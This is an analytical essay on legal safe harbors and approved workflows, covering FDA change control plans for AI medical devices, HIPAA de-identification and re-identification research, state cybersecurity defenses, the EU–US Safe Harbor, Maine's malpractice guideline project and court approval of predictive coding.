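A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule works badly for AI. A vendor might want to retrain its chest-scan software every few months on new images, and each retraining could change which tumors the software finds. Reviewing each new version separately would be slow, and some vendors would leave an inferior version in use instead.

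Congress added section 515C to the Act at the end of 2022 to deal with this. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes described in it without a new submission. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that plans for AI software have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
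- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version against set criteria, and release it to users.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan for the chest-scan software might let the vendor retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of tumors in a test set that the engineers have never used for training, raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans, and meet both limits for men, for women and for each brand of scanner. The vendor would then have to tell hospitals what had changed.

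If a retrained version finds 94% of the tumors and raises false alarms on 8% of healthy scans, the vendor can release it without asking the FDA. If it finds 96% but raises false alarms on 12%, the vendor cannot release it under the plan, even if many radiologists would prefer it. A version that also looks for broken ribs needs a new submission, because the plan does not cover that use.

Section 515C also allows a competitor seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its product only with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not with later versions released under the plan. Otherwise, a new product could win clearance by resembling software that the agency had never examined.

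Change control plans resemble executives' trading plans in that the regulator accepts a procedure in advance and relies on the company to follow it. They can also have a similar weakness, because a vendor can discard the versions that fail, much as executives could cancel the sales that would have cost them money. Suppose a retrained version really finds only 91% of tumors. On a test set with 500 tumors, it has about a 24% chance of reaching the 92% mark by luck. If the vendor tries five such versions, each on a fresh test set, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. A sound plan would limit the number of attempts or require the vendor to report the failures.

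These plans are attractive for professionals because the approval covers a way of making changes instead of a single version. A safe harbor for radiologists could likewise protect the use of a device "as updated under its authorized plan." If the law named version 3 of the software instead, radiologists could lose their protection when the hospital installed version 4.

Radiologists would still need to know about each update. A new version could find more tumors overall but miss more of the small ones near the heart, where radiologists had learned to trust the old version. A radiologist following a workflow written for the old version might then spend extra time checking the wrong part of the scan.

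### The radiology petition

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's center for devices has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI. Radiology accounts for more than 75% of cleared AI algorithms, according to RSNA (2026), the main North American society of radiologists. Companies in that field have the most to gain from lighter review.

In October 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai petitioned for a partial exemption from 510(k) clearance for software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities on scans and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's reasons, which included variable performance, the risk of false results, and the limits of monitoring devices already on the market.

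The agency also rejected the idea that a company's earlier clearances justify trusting it with the next product. A clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing even the cleared device, the agency wrote, as quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It suggested change control plans instead. That seems right, because a plan commits the company to tests the FDA has seen for a product it has reviewed, while an exemption based on past clearances would rest mostly on the company's reputation.

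### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

Change control plans work best when engineers can say in advance what a good output looks like. Chest-scan software has a short list of possible answers, while a generative assistant can receive almost any question and write almost any reply. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, with 26 questions, on August 18, 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not draft guidance and takes no position on whether the agency would need new legal powers.

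The agency asked for views on several ideas:

- **Risk:** it would place each device on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. At the independent end are systems that prescribe drugs by themselves.
- **Testing before sale:** the FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing of a representative sample, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. It proposed assessing a device's competency instead, by combining benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical settings.
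- **Monitoring after sale:** Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.
- **Foundation models:** these are general-purpose models that device makers often get from another company. The FDA asked about master files, which let a supplier give the agency confidential technical information that device makers can refer to in their own applications.

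Change control plans have a gap when a device uses another company's foundation model, because the plans are based on the assumption that the manufacturer decides when its software changes. If the manufacturer rents a model from an AI company and that company replaces it, the device may behave differently even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. The manufacturer would need a contract that fixes the model version, or at least guarantees enough notice to run its tests before the switch.

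Relying more on monitoring after sale is hard to reconcile with the April decision, in which the FDA cited the limits of such monitoring as a reason to keep review before sale. The agency could resolve this tension by improving monitoring. Until it does, accepting more uncertainty before sale means patients will be the first to encounter some errors.

The consultation closed on October 19 with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Device makers mostly want to keep the current system. Bettelheim reports that their trade group, AdvaMed, urged the FDA to keep its existing methods and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Individual companies' views varied more. MedTech Dive reported that one chief executive thought specific guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical, while another wanted the FDA to lead so that companies would not face a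 patchwork of rules.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave a more detailed reply in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supported the two scales but asked for clear criteria and worked examples. It also wanted the FDA to decide whether software is a device, under the section 520(o) exemptions, before assessing its risk. Its best point is that if a small difference in classification brings a much heavier regulatory burden, manufacturers will design products to fall on the lighter side instead of making them safer. The existing exemption already creates that incentive, because a vendor can stay outside device law by analyzing the radiologist's written report instead of the scan, even though the software will then miss everything the radiologist missed.

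Hospitals and other health care providers focused on who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm also asked for manufacturer accountability, along with change control plans and joint federal and state sandboxes. The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. It is separately seeking legal protection for doctors.

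The providers are right that a hospital cannot inspect or retrain a vendor's model, and small rural hospitals have few people who could test it. But the vendor cannot see what happens to the patients. If chest-scan software marks a scan as clear and another doctor finds a tumor eight months later, the evidence of the error is in the hospital's records. Making vendors responsible for monitoring will achieve little unless hospitals also have to send them patients' outcomes.

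## Data protection law: fixed lists, expert judgment and security standards

A hospital that sends patients' outcomes to an AI vendor has to comply with privacy law, and one way to do so is to remove whatever identifies the patients. American health privacy law offers two methods for this, so it can be used to compare how a rule and a standard handle the same problem. The rule is a fixed list of identifiers to remove, and the standard relies on an expert's judgment.

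### Two ways to de-identify a record

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, restricts how health care providers, insurers and their contractors use information that identifies a patient. The restrictions no longer apply once the information is de-identified, and a hospital may then share or even sell it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two methods:

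- **Safe Harbor:** the organization removes 18 types of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
- **Expert Determination:** a person with suitable statistical knowledge and experience finds that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small," and documents the analysis.

The 18 types include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, face photographs, most locations smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The last type is any other unique number, characteristic or code.

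HIPAA's Safe Harbor is stricter than an ordinary safe harbor in that the Privacy Rule lets an organization treat data as de-identified "only if" it uses one of the two methods. A hospital that leaves in one listed identifier needs an expert's documented finding and cannot just argue that nobody would have recognized the patient.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to send a patient's record to an AI vendor. The patient is a 91-year-old woman in northern Vermont who was once president of the state university. The vendor's software marked her chest scan as clear in June 2025, and a doctor found a tumor eight months later.

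| Item | Hospital's record | Safe Harbor version | Possible expert version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and record number | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Age | 91 | 90 or older | 80 or older |
| Sex | Female | Female | Female |
| Home | Vermont, ZIP code 05901 | Vermont, ZIP code 000 | New England |
| Clear scan | June 9, 2025 | 2025 | June 2025 |
| Tumor found | February 11, 2026 | 2026 | February 2026 |
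| Former job | University president | Removed | Removed |

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital can usually keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, but it can't keep 059 because the area with that prefix had 20,000 or fewer people in the 2000 census. Former jobs are not on the list by name, but HHS uses a nearly identical example, a "former president of the State University," to illustrate information that an organization would have to realize would identify someone.

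The Safe Harbor version is much less useful to the vendor. Because it gives only the years, the gap between the scan and the diagnosis could be anything from a day to almost two years. A tumor found the next day was almost certainly there when the software marked the scan as clear, but one found almost two years later may have developed since. The expert version keeps the months and compensates by making the age and location less precise.

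To judge the risk, the expert would ask whether the record is distinctive, whether another source, such as a voter list, contains the patient's name, and whether anyone could match the two. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of Americans. The combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for only about 0.04%, though that is still more than 100,000 people.

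Suppose the expert version makes the woman indistinguishable from 39 other patients in the data. Someone who knew only that she was among them would have a 1 in 40 chance of picking her record. HHS has set no number for "very small" risk, so the expert has to decide whether 1 in 40 is low enough for this vendor. HHS also does not require experts to hold a particular degree or certificate, and the hospital seeking approval normally pays them.

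The list is cheaper and more predictable, but its actual knowledge test gives hospitals a reason not to ask what a vendor's models can do. According to HHS, a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it knows about studies of re-identification, but it does if the recipient of the data says that it has an algorithm that can identify the patients. A hospital that never asks may therefore be in a better legal position than one that does.

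Lawmakers could still copy the two-method design for professional use of AI. For example, radiologists could qualify for protection either by spending one minute on each scan or by following another method that a qualified statistician had documented to be at least as safe. The second option would help experts who need only forty seconds per scan.

### Tests of the fixed list

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) examined 14 successful attacks on supposedly anonymous data. On average, the attackers identified about 26% of records, or 34% in health data. But in 12 of the 14 attacks, nobody had de-identified the data to an existing standard. In the most famous attack, a researcher found the Massachusetts governor's hospital record using his full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Safe Harbor would have reduced the birth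 date to a year and shortened the ZIP code.

Only one of the health attacks tested data that met the Safe Harbor standard. In that study, commissioned by HHS, Kwok and Lafky compared 15,000 hospital admission records with a marketing database of 30,000 people. They found 20 apparent matches, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, but only two were correct, or 0.013% of the records. An attacker without access to the hospital's files would not have known which two.

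Later tests used more than basic demographics and found higher risks. *Risks to Patient Privacy* matched news stories to Maine's statewide hospital data. The match rate was 28.3% for the data as released and 3.2% after the researchers redacted it to the Safe Harbor standard. Redaction therefore removed most of the risk, but people whose accidents make the news are unusually easy to find.

*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, by Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, reports the highest re-identification rate. The researchers tested data from a study of pollution in California homes. One team tried to name the participants while another kept the answers secret. The first team paid $35 for property tax records, which listed owners' names alongside details such as the number of bedrooms and the year of construction. It correctly named 8 of 32 participants (25%) in one neighborhood. When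 the data gave birth years only in ranges of 10 or 20 years, it named one.

The 25% figure is a poor guide to the risk in a large hospital's data, because these were not patient records and the attackers knew which small communities the study covered. But the experiment shows how a fixed list can fail. The 18 identifiers do not include the number of bedrooms in a house, which is harmless in most medical data but very revealing in a study of homes. An expert examining this dataset might have noticed the problem.

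### Doctors' notes and language models

The list is easy to apply to a table, where a hospital can delete the column of names. Doctors' notes are harder because a name can appear anywhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which one trained model found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Even at 97%, a tool would miss at least one name in about one of every seven notes that contain five names, assuming it finds or misses each name independently. The developers of another tool, described in *TIDE 2.0* (2026), expressly do not claim that its output meets the Safe Harbor standard.

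Language models may also identify patients from notes that contain no listed identifiers. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with a standard tool and trained a language model to infer six facts from the remaining text: sex, home borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and type of insurance. They counted how many patients in the full database matched the model's answers. The best attack had an estimated 0.34% chance of picking the right person from a note, compared with at most 0.0091% for guessing the most common answers.

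That is a 37-fold increase over guessing, so it does not measure how much language models add to older methods of analysis. Comparing 0.34% with Kwok and Lafky's 0.013% would also be misleading, because Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had a complete list of the hospital's patients, whereas Kwok and Lafky used a marketing database that was for sale.

However, the model was BERT, a small system from 2018 far weaker than current models, and the attack chose at random among the patients who matched. Jiang and colleagues point out that an AI agent could narrow the choice by searching the web and social media. The real risk today could therefore be well above or well below 0.34%, depending mostly on what the attacker already knows.

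In the same study, a model given only a patient's diagnosis predicted the patient's borough better than chance, scoring 58.6 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 78.4 with the de-identified note and 82.8 with the original note. The researchers conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that Safe Harbor leaves in. That goes too far, because a borough has hundreds of thousands of residents or more, while a name and phone number identify one person. But removing more identifiers would not solve the problem they found, since the revealing details are often the medical facts that make the note useful.

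Expert Determination can adapt to better models more easily than a fixed list can. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes that a hospital simulate an attacker that uses a language model to extract clues from each document and rank possible patients. The audit produces a shortlist that contains the true patient at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can redact more or withhold the document. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11, which a hospital could use to set a minimum shortlist length. The audit covers only the simulated attacker, so an expert would need to repeat it for new releases as models improve. HHS notes that some experts already put time limits on their findings.

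### Ohio's defense for data breaches

De-identification reduces the harm if data reaches the wrong people. But organizations can't de-identify some data, such as a law firm's client files, and the clients may sue for negligence if hackers steal it. Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect on November 2, 2018, gives organizations a defense to those claims. LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* describes Ohio as the first state to encourage strong security with an incentive instead of a punishment.

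The text is in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. An organization has an affirmative defense to tort claims (claims for wrongful injury, such as negligence) alleging that a lack of reasonable security led to a data breach. It must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. Most organizations can choose from a list that includes:

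- the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency
- the Center for Internet Security's critical security controls
- the ISO 27000 family of international standards

Organizations subject to certain federal security laws, such as hospitals under HIPAA, can rely on those requirements. The payment card industry's standard counts only when combined with another listed framework. An organization must scale its program to its size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools, so a two-lawyer firm doesn't need the same program as a bank.

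Suppose hackers steal Social Security numbers from a law firm that follows the NIST framework. If the firm proves that it met the Act's conditions, its clients' negligence claims fail. The Act does not block a disciplinary case or a claim that the firm broke a contractual promise to keep the files safe. It also might not help if clients in another state sued there under that state's law.

The firm would also find it hard to win quickly. Deciding whether a security program "reasonably conforms" to a long framework will often require documents and expert witnesses, whereas a judge can read a company's warnings beside a forecast. The NIST framework is a set of voluntary goals with no official pass mark. The Act narrows the dispute from whether security was reasonable to whether it reasonably conformed to a framework. As under Utah's chatbot law, the firm can also lose the defense by breaking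 its own rules, for example by leaving a critical flaw unpatched for 90 days when its program requires critical updates within 30.

Ohio dealt with changing technology by requiring organizations to follow the current version of a framework and giving them one year to conform after a revision. NIST published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2024, so organizations using the previous version had until February 2025 to switch, and the legislature did not have to pass anything. This avoids much of the delay that slowed changes to the rules on executives' trading plans, but it gives private standards bodies a lot of influence over who is protected.

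Under the rule for combined frameworks, an organization that uses two frameworks, both of which are revised, has until one year after the later revision to adopt both revisions. Oddly, an organization whose first framework changed in January and whose second changed in December could argue that it had almost two years to adopt the January revision.

### The states that followed

Several states have since passed related laws, but many offer a different kind of protection:

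| State | Year passed | Protection | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2021 | Affirmative defense to data breach claims | A written security program that meets the law's standards |
| Connecticut | 2021 | No punitive damages in tort claims | A program that conforms to a recognized framework |
| Iowa | 2023 | Affirmative defense to tort claims | A program that conforms to a recognized framework |
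| Tennessee | 2024 | No liability in class actions | No gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Nebraska | 2025 | No liability in class actions | No gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas | 2025 | No punitive damages against businesses with fewer than 250 employees | A program suited to the size of the business |
| Oklahoma | 2025, in force from January 2026 | Protection from state civil penalties | Reasonable safeguards and proper notice of the breach |

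The Tennessee and Nebraska laws are closer to immunity than to a safe harbor for good practice, because a company qualifies without having any particular security program. Their limits on class actions can end most claims, since a stolen Social Security number may cost each victim too little to justify a separate lawsuit.

Victims can recover more in Connecticut and Texas. Those states' laws block only punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond what the victim lost, so victims can still recover their actual losses. (This Texas law is separate from the state's AI law, which also dates from 2025.) Utah's law has a useful exception like the one in the chest-scan statute. A company loses the defense if it knew about a threat and failed to act within a reasonable time, and the threat caused the breach.

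Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, objecting that broad protection for companies that only "substantially" complied would encourage them to do the minimum. Morse describes the same pull toward the boundary. The concern is serious for companies that already exceed the frameworks, but many small businesses have no written security program, and even the minimum would be an improvement for them.

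There is little public evidence that companies have won cases with Ohio's defense or that it has improved their security. Courts rarely decide whether a defendant's security was good enough, since many breach cases settle and others fail because the victims cannot show that the theft harmed them. The law's effect on security is hard to isolate because companies have other reasons to adopt the same frameworks, including demands from insurers and customers. A good study would compare similar companies in Ohio and neighboring states before and after 2018, but it would need data on security practices that most companies keep private.

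Many states offer a simpler incentive by excusing companies from telling people about a breach if the stolen data was encrypted.

### Reduced penalties under federal law

Congress gave health care organizations weaker protection. Public Law 116-321, which took effect in January 2021, requires HHS to consider whether an organization had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include practices based on NIST standards and on guidelines that HHS developed with the health care industry. If the organization shows that it did, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or agree to milder corrective measures.

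The law does not guarantee any particular reduction, and it does not affect patients' lawsuits. HHS cannot increase a fine because an organization lacked recognized practices. The 12-month condition is good because a hospital cannot qualify by writing a program the week after an attack.

A hospital in Ohio might use the same compliance records under both laws. If hackers stole patients' files, proof that the hospital had followed HIPAA's security requirements could defeat a negligence claim under state law, while proof of a year of recognized security practices might only lower its federal fine. The federal approach leaves victims' claims intact, but it gives the hospital less certainty about the legal benefit of investing in security.

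### The EU–US Safe Harbor

European law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission agreed to treat American companies as providing adequate protection if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Companies certified themselves to the US Commerce Department each year, and the Federal Trade Commission could take action against those that broke their promises. More than 4,000 companies eventually joined.

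Nobody had to check a company's practices before it joined, and early enforcement was weak. In 2008 the consultancy Galexia found that only 348 of the 1,597 organizations on the official list met even the basic requirements, such as offering a way to resolve complaints. The commission brought its first case over a false claim of membership in 2009, nine years after the program began.

The program ended for a different reason. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed mass surveillance. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the Commission's decision because companies' promises did not bind the American government, national security requirements overrode the privacy principles, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge the surveillance in court.

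The court expressly accepted that a system could use self-certification, but it required effective supervision that could detect and punish violations. The case is therefore not proof that self-certification does not work, although people sometimes cite it that way. A self-certified AI workflow could meet the court's test if someone regularly inspected a sample of professionals' records. Utah's chatbot defense comes closer to the weakness that Galexia found, because it requires companies to file a policy but does not require any official to review it.

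Companies that had relied on Safe Harbor had to find another legal basis for their transfers, even if they had kept every promise they made under it. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, also used self-certification, and the same court struck it down in 2020, again mainly over surveillance. A professional who follows an approved AI workflow could face a similar problem if a court invalidated the rule behind it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by stating that work done while the rule was in force remains protected.

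### European codes and certificates

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, offers weaker rewards for following approved practices. A trade association can write a code of conduct for its members and ask a regulator to approve it. An organization can also have particular data processing certified by a regulator or an accredited body, for up to three years at a time.

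Both can help an organization show that it complies with the law, and regulators must take them into account when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large. They can also support transfers of data outside the EU if the recipient makes binding commitments. But neither is a complete defense. Under the regulation, a certificate does not reduce an organization's responsibility to comply, and people harmed by a violation can still claim compensation. If a certified hospital illegally shared patients' scans with an AI vendor, it could still face a fine and claims from the patients.

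## Clinical guidelines and machine-assisted document review as protected practice

Most of the data protection laws protect organizations, but two American precedents come closer to protecting an individual professional who follows an approved workflow. In the 1990s several states let doctors defend against malpractice claims by showing that they had followed official clinical guidelines, but doctors almost never used the defense. Since 2012 federal courts have let lawyers use software to sort documents for lawsuits, and that practice has become established.

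### Maine's demonstration project

Clinical guidelines recommend how to diagnose or treat a condition, and doctors' associations write most of them. In April 1990 Maine's legislature set up a pilot program in which certain guidelines would also protect doctors in court. It hoped to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

A car crash victim who is awake, has no neck pain and shows no sign of nerve damage is very unlikely to have a broken neck, but many doctors would X-ray the neck anyway for fear of a lawsuit. Maine's guideline specified when the X-ray was necessary. A doctor who followed it and was later sued for not ordering an X-ray had an affirmative defense.

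Committees made up mostly of doctors chose the guidelines, and the state's medical licensing board then adopted them as regulations. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists the topics:

| Specialty | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 9 | Cesarean delivery when labor stalls, fetal distress, prolonged pregnancy |
| Anesthesiology | 4 | Monitoring during anesthesia, tests before an operation |
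| Radiology | 4 | Screening mammograms, ultrasound in pregnancy |
| Emergency medicine | 2 | Neck X-rays, patient transfers |

Participation was voluntary, and more than 400 doctors joined. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that participation ranged from 58% of anesthesiologists to 90% of obstetricians and gynecologists. Cardiologists considered joining but decided against it.

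### Why patients could not use the guidelines

A doctor could cite a guideline as a defense, but a patient could not use the doctor's departure from it as evidence of negligence unless the doctor had raised it first. The Maine Legislature's *House Amendment to S.P. 782, L.D. 2023* offered the original bill's defense to doctors' employers as well. Lawyers for injured patients opposed the bill, probably mainly because the defense was one-sided.

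The project let doctors, but not patients, use the guidelines in lawsuits because it needed to recruit doctors. If patients could have used them too, joining might have made a doctor easier to sue. According to GAO, legal protection was essential because the project was trying to change how doctors practiced.

Hall adds an argument from principle in defending a milder rule in the new malpractice restatement. Under that rule, evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find for the doctor, even if no defense expert testifies about the standard of care. A patient who shows only that the doctor departed from a guideline still needs an expert.

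Hall gives the example of a woman at ordinary risk of breast cancer whose doctor follows a federal task force and advises a mammogram every two years. Another respected body recommends one every year, so the doctor has departed from one guideline by following another. The doctor needs to meet only one acceptable standard, and the patient bears the burden of proof. Hall adds that guidelines often describe ideal care rather than the minimum.

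This argument is weaker when a guideline does set a minimum. If nearly every competent radiologist spends at least a minute on a chest scan, a patient should be able to tell the jury that this radiologist spent ten seconds. Under Maine's approach, the patient could still prove the ten seconds and call an expert to say it was too short, but couldn't cite the state's one-minute rule as proof.

### A defense that almost nobody raised

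Five years into the project, insurers had reported one claim in which a participating doctor relied on a guideline, according to Mello and Kachalia. The legislature extended the project to eight years and then let it expire. By then nobody had used the defense in court.

The guidelines covered only an estimated 3% to 4% of medical practice in the state. Individual doctors are rarely sued, so protecting a few hundred of them for a few procedures was bound to produce few test cases.

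The doctors' own lawyers were another obstacle. A malpractice insurer and the lawyer it hires decide how to defend a claim, and the doctor may have little say. Many defense lawyers preferred to present the doctor as thoughtful and experienced, and worried that a checklist would undermine that image. They were also reluctant to take an untested statute to the state's highest court. GAO found that a leading insurer had written to its doctors questioning whether the guidelines would protect them.

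The project could still have changed how doctors practiced, since a defense may make people feel safer even if they never use it. A federal evaluation, which Mello and Kachalia summarize, compared obstetric care in Maine with care there in earlier years and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Cesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell by as much or more in the comparison groups. Participating doctors did improve more than others in following the fetal distress guideline, and they documented their compliance more often.

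Only 38% of Maine doctors surveyed thought the project had reduced their malpractice risk, and 25% thought it had reduced defensive medicine. One in five said they had changed their practice, and many of the others believed they were already following the guidelines.

GAO tried to measure the effect on defensive medicine directly but could not. Its *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) explains that the state's main malpractice insurer would have had to combine records from six incompatible claims systems. An AI safe harbor could easily run into the same problem if hospitals and insurers record AI errors differently.

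Other states learned even less from their own versions, as Mello and Kachalia describe:

- **Florida** ran a four-year project from 1994 that covered only cesarean deliveries. About 20% of eligible obstetricians joined, and by January 1998 the evaluators knew of no case in which one had used the defense.
- **Minnesota** passed a law in 1992 that made compliance with state-approved guidelines an absolute defense. The state did not renew the program and now keeps guidelines written by local review committees out of malpractice trials altogether.
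- **Vermont** passed a similar law the same year, and no information about its results seems to survive.
- **Kentucky** presumes that a provider met the standard of care if the provider followed guidelines approved by the state's workers' compensation program. The presumption covers only the treatment of workplace injuries.

### What Oregon's closed claims show

Oregon's health policy office examined old malpractice claims and asked how they would have ended if the state had had a safe harbor. The main publication is *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia, Little and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2014). The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded the work and describes the wider project in *Carilion Medical Center*, a page of grant summaries.

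Reviewers examined 907 claims from 2002 to 2009. The table combines AHRQ's figures with the counts in Ubel (2014), a physician's summary of the study:

| Finding | Claims | Share of 907 |
|---|---|---|
| An existing guideline applied | 133 | 15% |
| A safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor | 3 | 0.3% |
| The result would have changed in the patient's favor | 14 | 1.5% |
| The claim would have been resolved faster | About 86 | 9.5% |
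| Following a guideline would have avoided the harm | 41 | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract puts the changes in doctors' favor at 1%, which is again about three of the 266 claims. The 14 changes in patients' favor occur only if patients can use the guidelines too. Under a rule like Maine's, those patients would still have lost.

A safe harbor that both sides could invoke would have hurt Oregon's doctors more often than it helped them. The effect was small mainly because few claims matched a guideline, even though the reviewers counted every guideline in a national database. Doctors who had followed an applicable guideline also already tended to win, so a formal defense would have added little. In about half of the cases where a guideline applied, the doctor hadn't followed it and could not have claimed protection.

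Guidelines also cannot settle every dispute. Two respected guidelines may conflict, as with mammograms, and the parties may argue over which one applies. The parties may also agree that the care was poor but disagree about whether it caused the harm, for example when a tumor may already have been untreatable.

The paper's title emphasizes patient safety because of the 41 avoidable injuries. That figure is best read as an upper limit on what a safe harbor could have prevented among these claims, since it assumes that every doctor would have followed the guidelines. When the researchers surveyed more than 2,000 health care providers, 82% of respondents agreed that a safe harbor would make them follow guidelines more closely. Maine offers better evidence than the survey because doctors there had a real safe harbor, and only one in five reported changing anything. But only a fraction of medical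 injuries lead to lawsuits, so better compliance could also prevent harm that never appears in claims data.

AHRQ reports that a safe harbor would have saved an estimated $4 million in Oregon in 2008, excluding the cost of running it. Someone would have to choose the guidelines, keep them current and settle disputes about which cases they cover. Mello and Kachalia raise another risk: medical societies might weaken their guidelines once they knew the guidelines could protect members in court.

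An approved workflow for AI could have more effect than we would expect from these numbers. A workflow for chest-scan software would apply to every scan read with that software, so it would cover a much larger share of the relevant claims. Compliance might also matter more to the outcome of a claim. Oregon's compliant doctors probably won because experts broadly agreed on what good care was, and experts do not yet agree on how closely a radiologist should check AI. But a workflow for one kind of scan would not apply to most malpractice claims, and the doctor's insurer would have to be willing to use the defense.

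### Predictive coding reaches the courts

Lawyers have had more success with an approved use of software. During discovery, a large company may have to search millions of emails for documents the other side has requested. For years lawyers searched by keyword and then paid people to read the results, which was slow and expensive.

Predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review, replaces much of that reading. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The lawyers correct some of its results and retrain it, repeating this until it finds few new relevant documents.

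Many lawyers hesitated to use machine-assisted document review until a judge had approved it. In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. Under the protocol, lawyers would first label a random sample of 2,399 documents. They would then train the software in seven rounds, checking at least 500 documents in each, and finish by sampling 2,399 of the documents the software had rejected.

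The defendant wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to set that limit in advance, because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked lower. He also wrote that the ruling did not endorse any vendor or tool, and kept the vendors' names out of the body of the opinion.

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a dispute between mining companies, Peck described it as settled law that courts would let a party use predictive coding. He warned against holding the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, because that would discourage people from using it.

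In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), an employee suing the city asked Judge Peck to make the city search its documents with predictive coding instead of keywords. Peck agreed that predictive coding was generally better and cheaper, but he denied the request because the party that holds the documents is normally best placed to choose how to search them. He added that refusing to use such software might one day be unreasonable, but was not yet.

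Together the three rulings work much like a safe harbor, since they allow a method without requiring it. Their legal protection is weaker because no statute guarantees it, a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and an opponent can still argue that a particular search was poor. But lawyers could now be fairly confident that a judge would not reject their work merely because software had done most of the sorting.

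### Recall, precision and sampling

Judges and opponents need a way to tell a good search from a poor one. They mainly use two measures:

- **Recall** is the share of all the relevant documents that the search found.
- **Precision** is the share of the documents found that are actually relevant.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 emails, of which 20,000 are relevant. Its search selects 20,000 emails, of which 16,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. It misses the other 4,000 relevant emails, so recall is also 80%. Selecting every email would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 2%, and the opposing party would have to read a million emails.

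In a real case nobody knows how many relevant emails the search missed, so the lawyers estimate the number from a sample. Suppose they read 2,400 of the 980,000 rejected emails at random and find 10 relevant ones. That is 0.42% of the sample, which implies about 4,080 relevant emails among all those rejected. Estimated recall is then:

16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 4,080) ≈ 80%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 emails. Given sampling error, true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 89%. A larger sample would narrow the range but take longer to read.

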